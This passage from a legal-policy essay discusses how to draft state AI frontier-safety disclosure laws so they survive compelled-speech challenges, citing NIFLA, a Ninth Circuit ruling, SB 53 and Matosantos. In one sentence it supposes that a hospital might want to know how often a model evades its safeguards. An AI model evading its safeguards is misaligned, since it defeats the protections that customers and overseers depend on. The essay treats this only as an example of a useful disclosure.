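Draft B could follow the first piece of advice by requiring a developer to publish which biological-weapons tests it ran, how the model scored and what safeguards the developer added. Requiring an opinion on whether the model is "unacceptably dangerous" would be riskier. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2024, when it contrasted the Design Code's assessments with a California privacy rule for companies that handle the data of at least 10 million consumers. Those companies must disclose figures such as the number of data-deletion requests they received, which the court described as "purely factual information." A frontier law could likewise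 require a developer to report how many critical safety incidents it had in a year.

The public may not learn enough from facts alone, because most readers cannot interpret a test score. As a compromise, one section of the statute could require developers to disclose their scores and another could require them to interpret those scores, so that a court can strike the second section and keep the first.

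The act could connect the disclosure to a product by requiring developers to publish it with each model they release. The legislature could explain in the findings how customers would use the disclosure. For example, a hospital choosing a model might want to know how often the model evades its safeguards. Models that a company uses only internally may have no customers, so draft B should put any duty to report on them in a separate section.

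The advice to avoid the state's framing is the hardest to follow, because a law on catastrophic risk has to define catastrophe. But the state can specify which dangers a company must test for without requiring it to agree that they are likely. Like SB 53, draft B could let developers set their own risk thresholds and say openly that they consider a scenario far-fetched, although this would also let a company with lax standards comply.

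Sokhansanj and Arnold also suggest that judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works, though they stress that this is not a formal legal rule. If they are right, "describe the safeguards on this model" is safer wording than "warn users of the dangers of this model," even where both would produce much the same document.

### What drafting cannot fix

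Separating the parts does not help if the frontier provision is itself unconstitutional. If a court decides that published risk assessments are compelled opinions on a contested subject, it could strike down that duty whether it appears in draft A, draft B or a separate act. Better wording improves the odds, but the courts have not settled which test applies to AI disclosures, so a provision that closely follows the current cases could still be struck down under a later one.

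That next case may have nothing to do with AI. *NIFLA* concerned pregnancy centers, but it made disclosure laws in general harder to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that hurts better statutes, and drafters in one state can't control what other states pass.

The surest way to reduce the risk is to compel less speech. Connecticut's section 2 takes this approach by focusing mostly on whistleblower protection, but it gives the public much less information than a law that requires a safety framework. Legislators have to decide how much legal risk to accept in exchange for that information.

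Drafting also cannot prevent a trial judge from blocking too much of an act, or an attorney general from agreeing not to enforce it during a lawsuit. A drafter can limit the disruption by making deadlines run from the day each duty becomes enforceable. In *Matosantos*, a court-ordered pause made many of the challenged act's deadlines impossible to meet, so the California Supreme Court had to move them back by four months.
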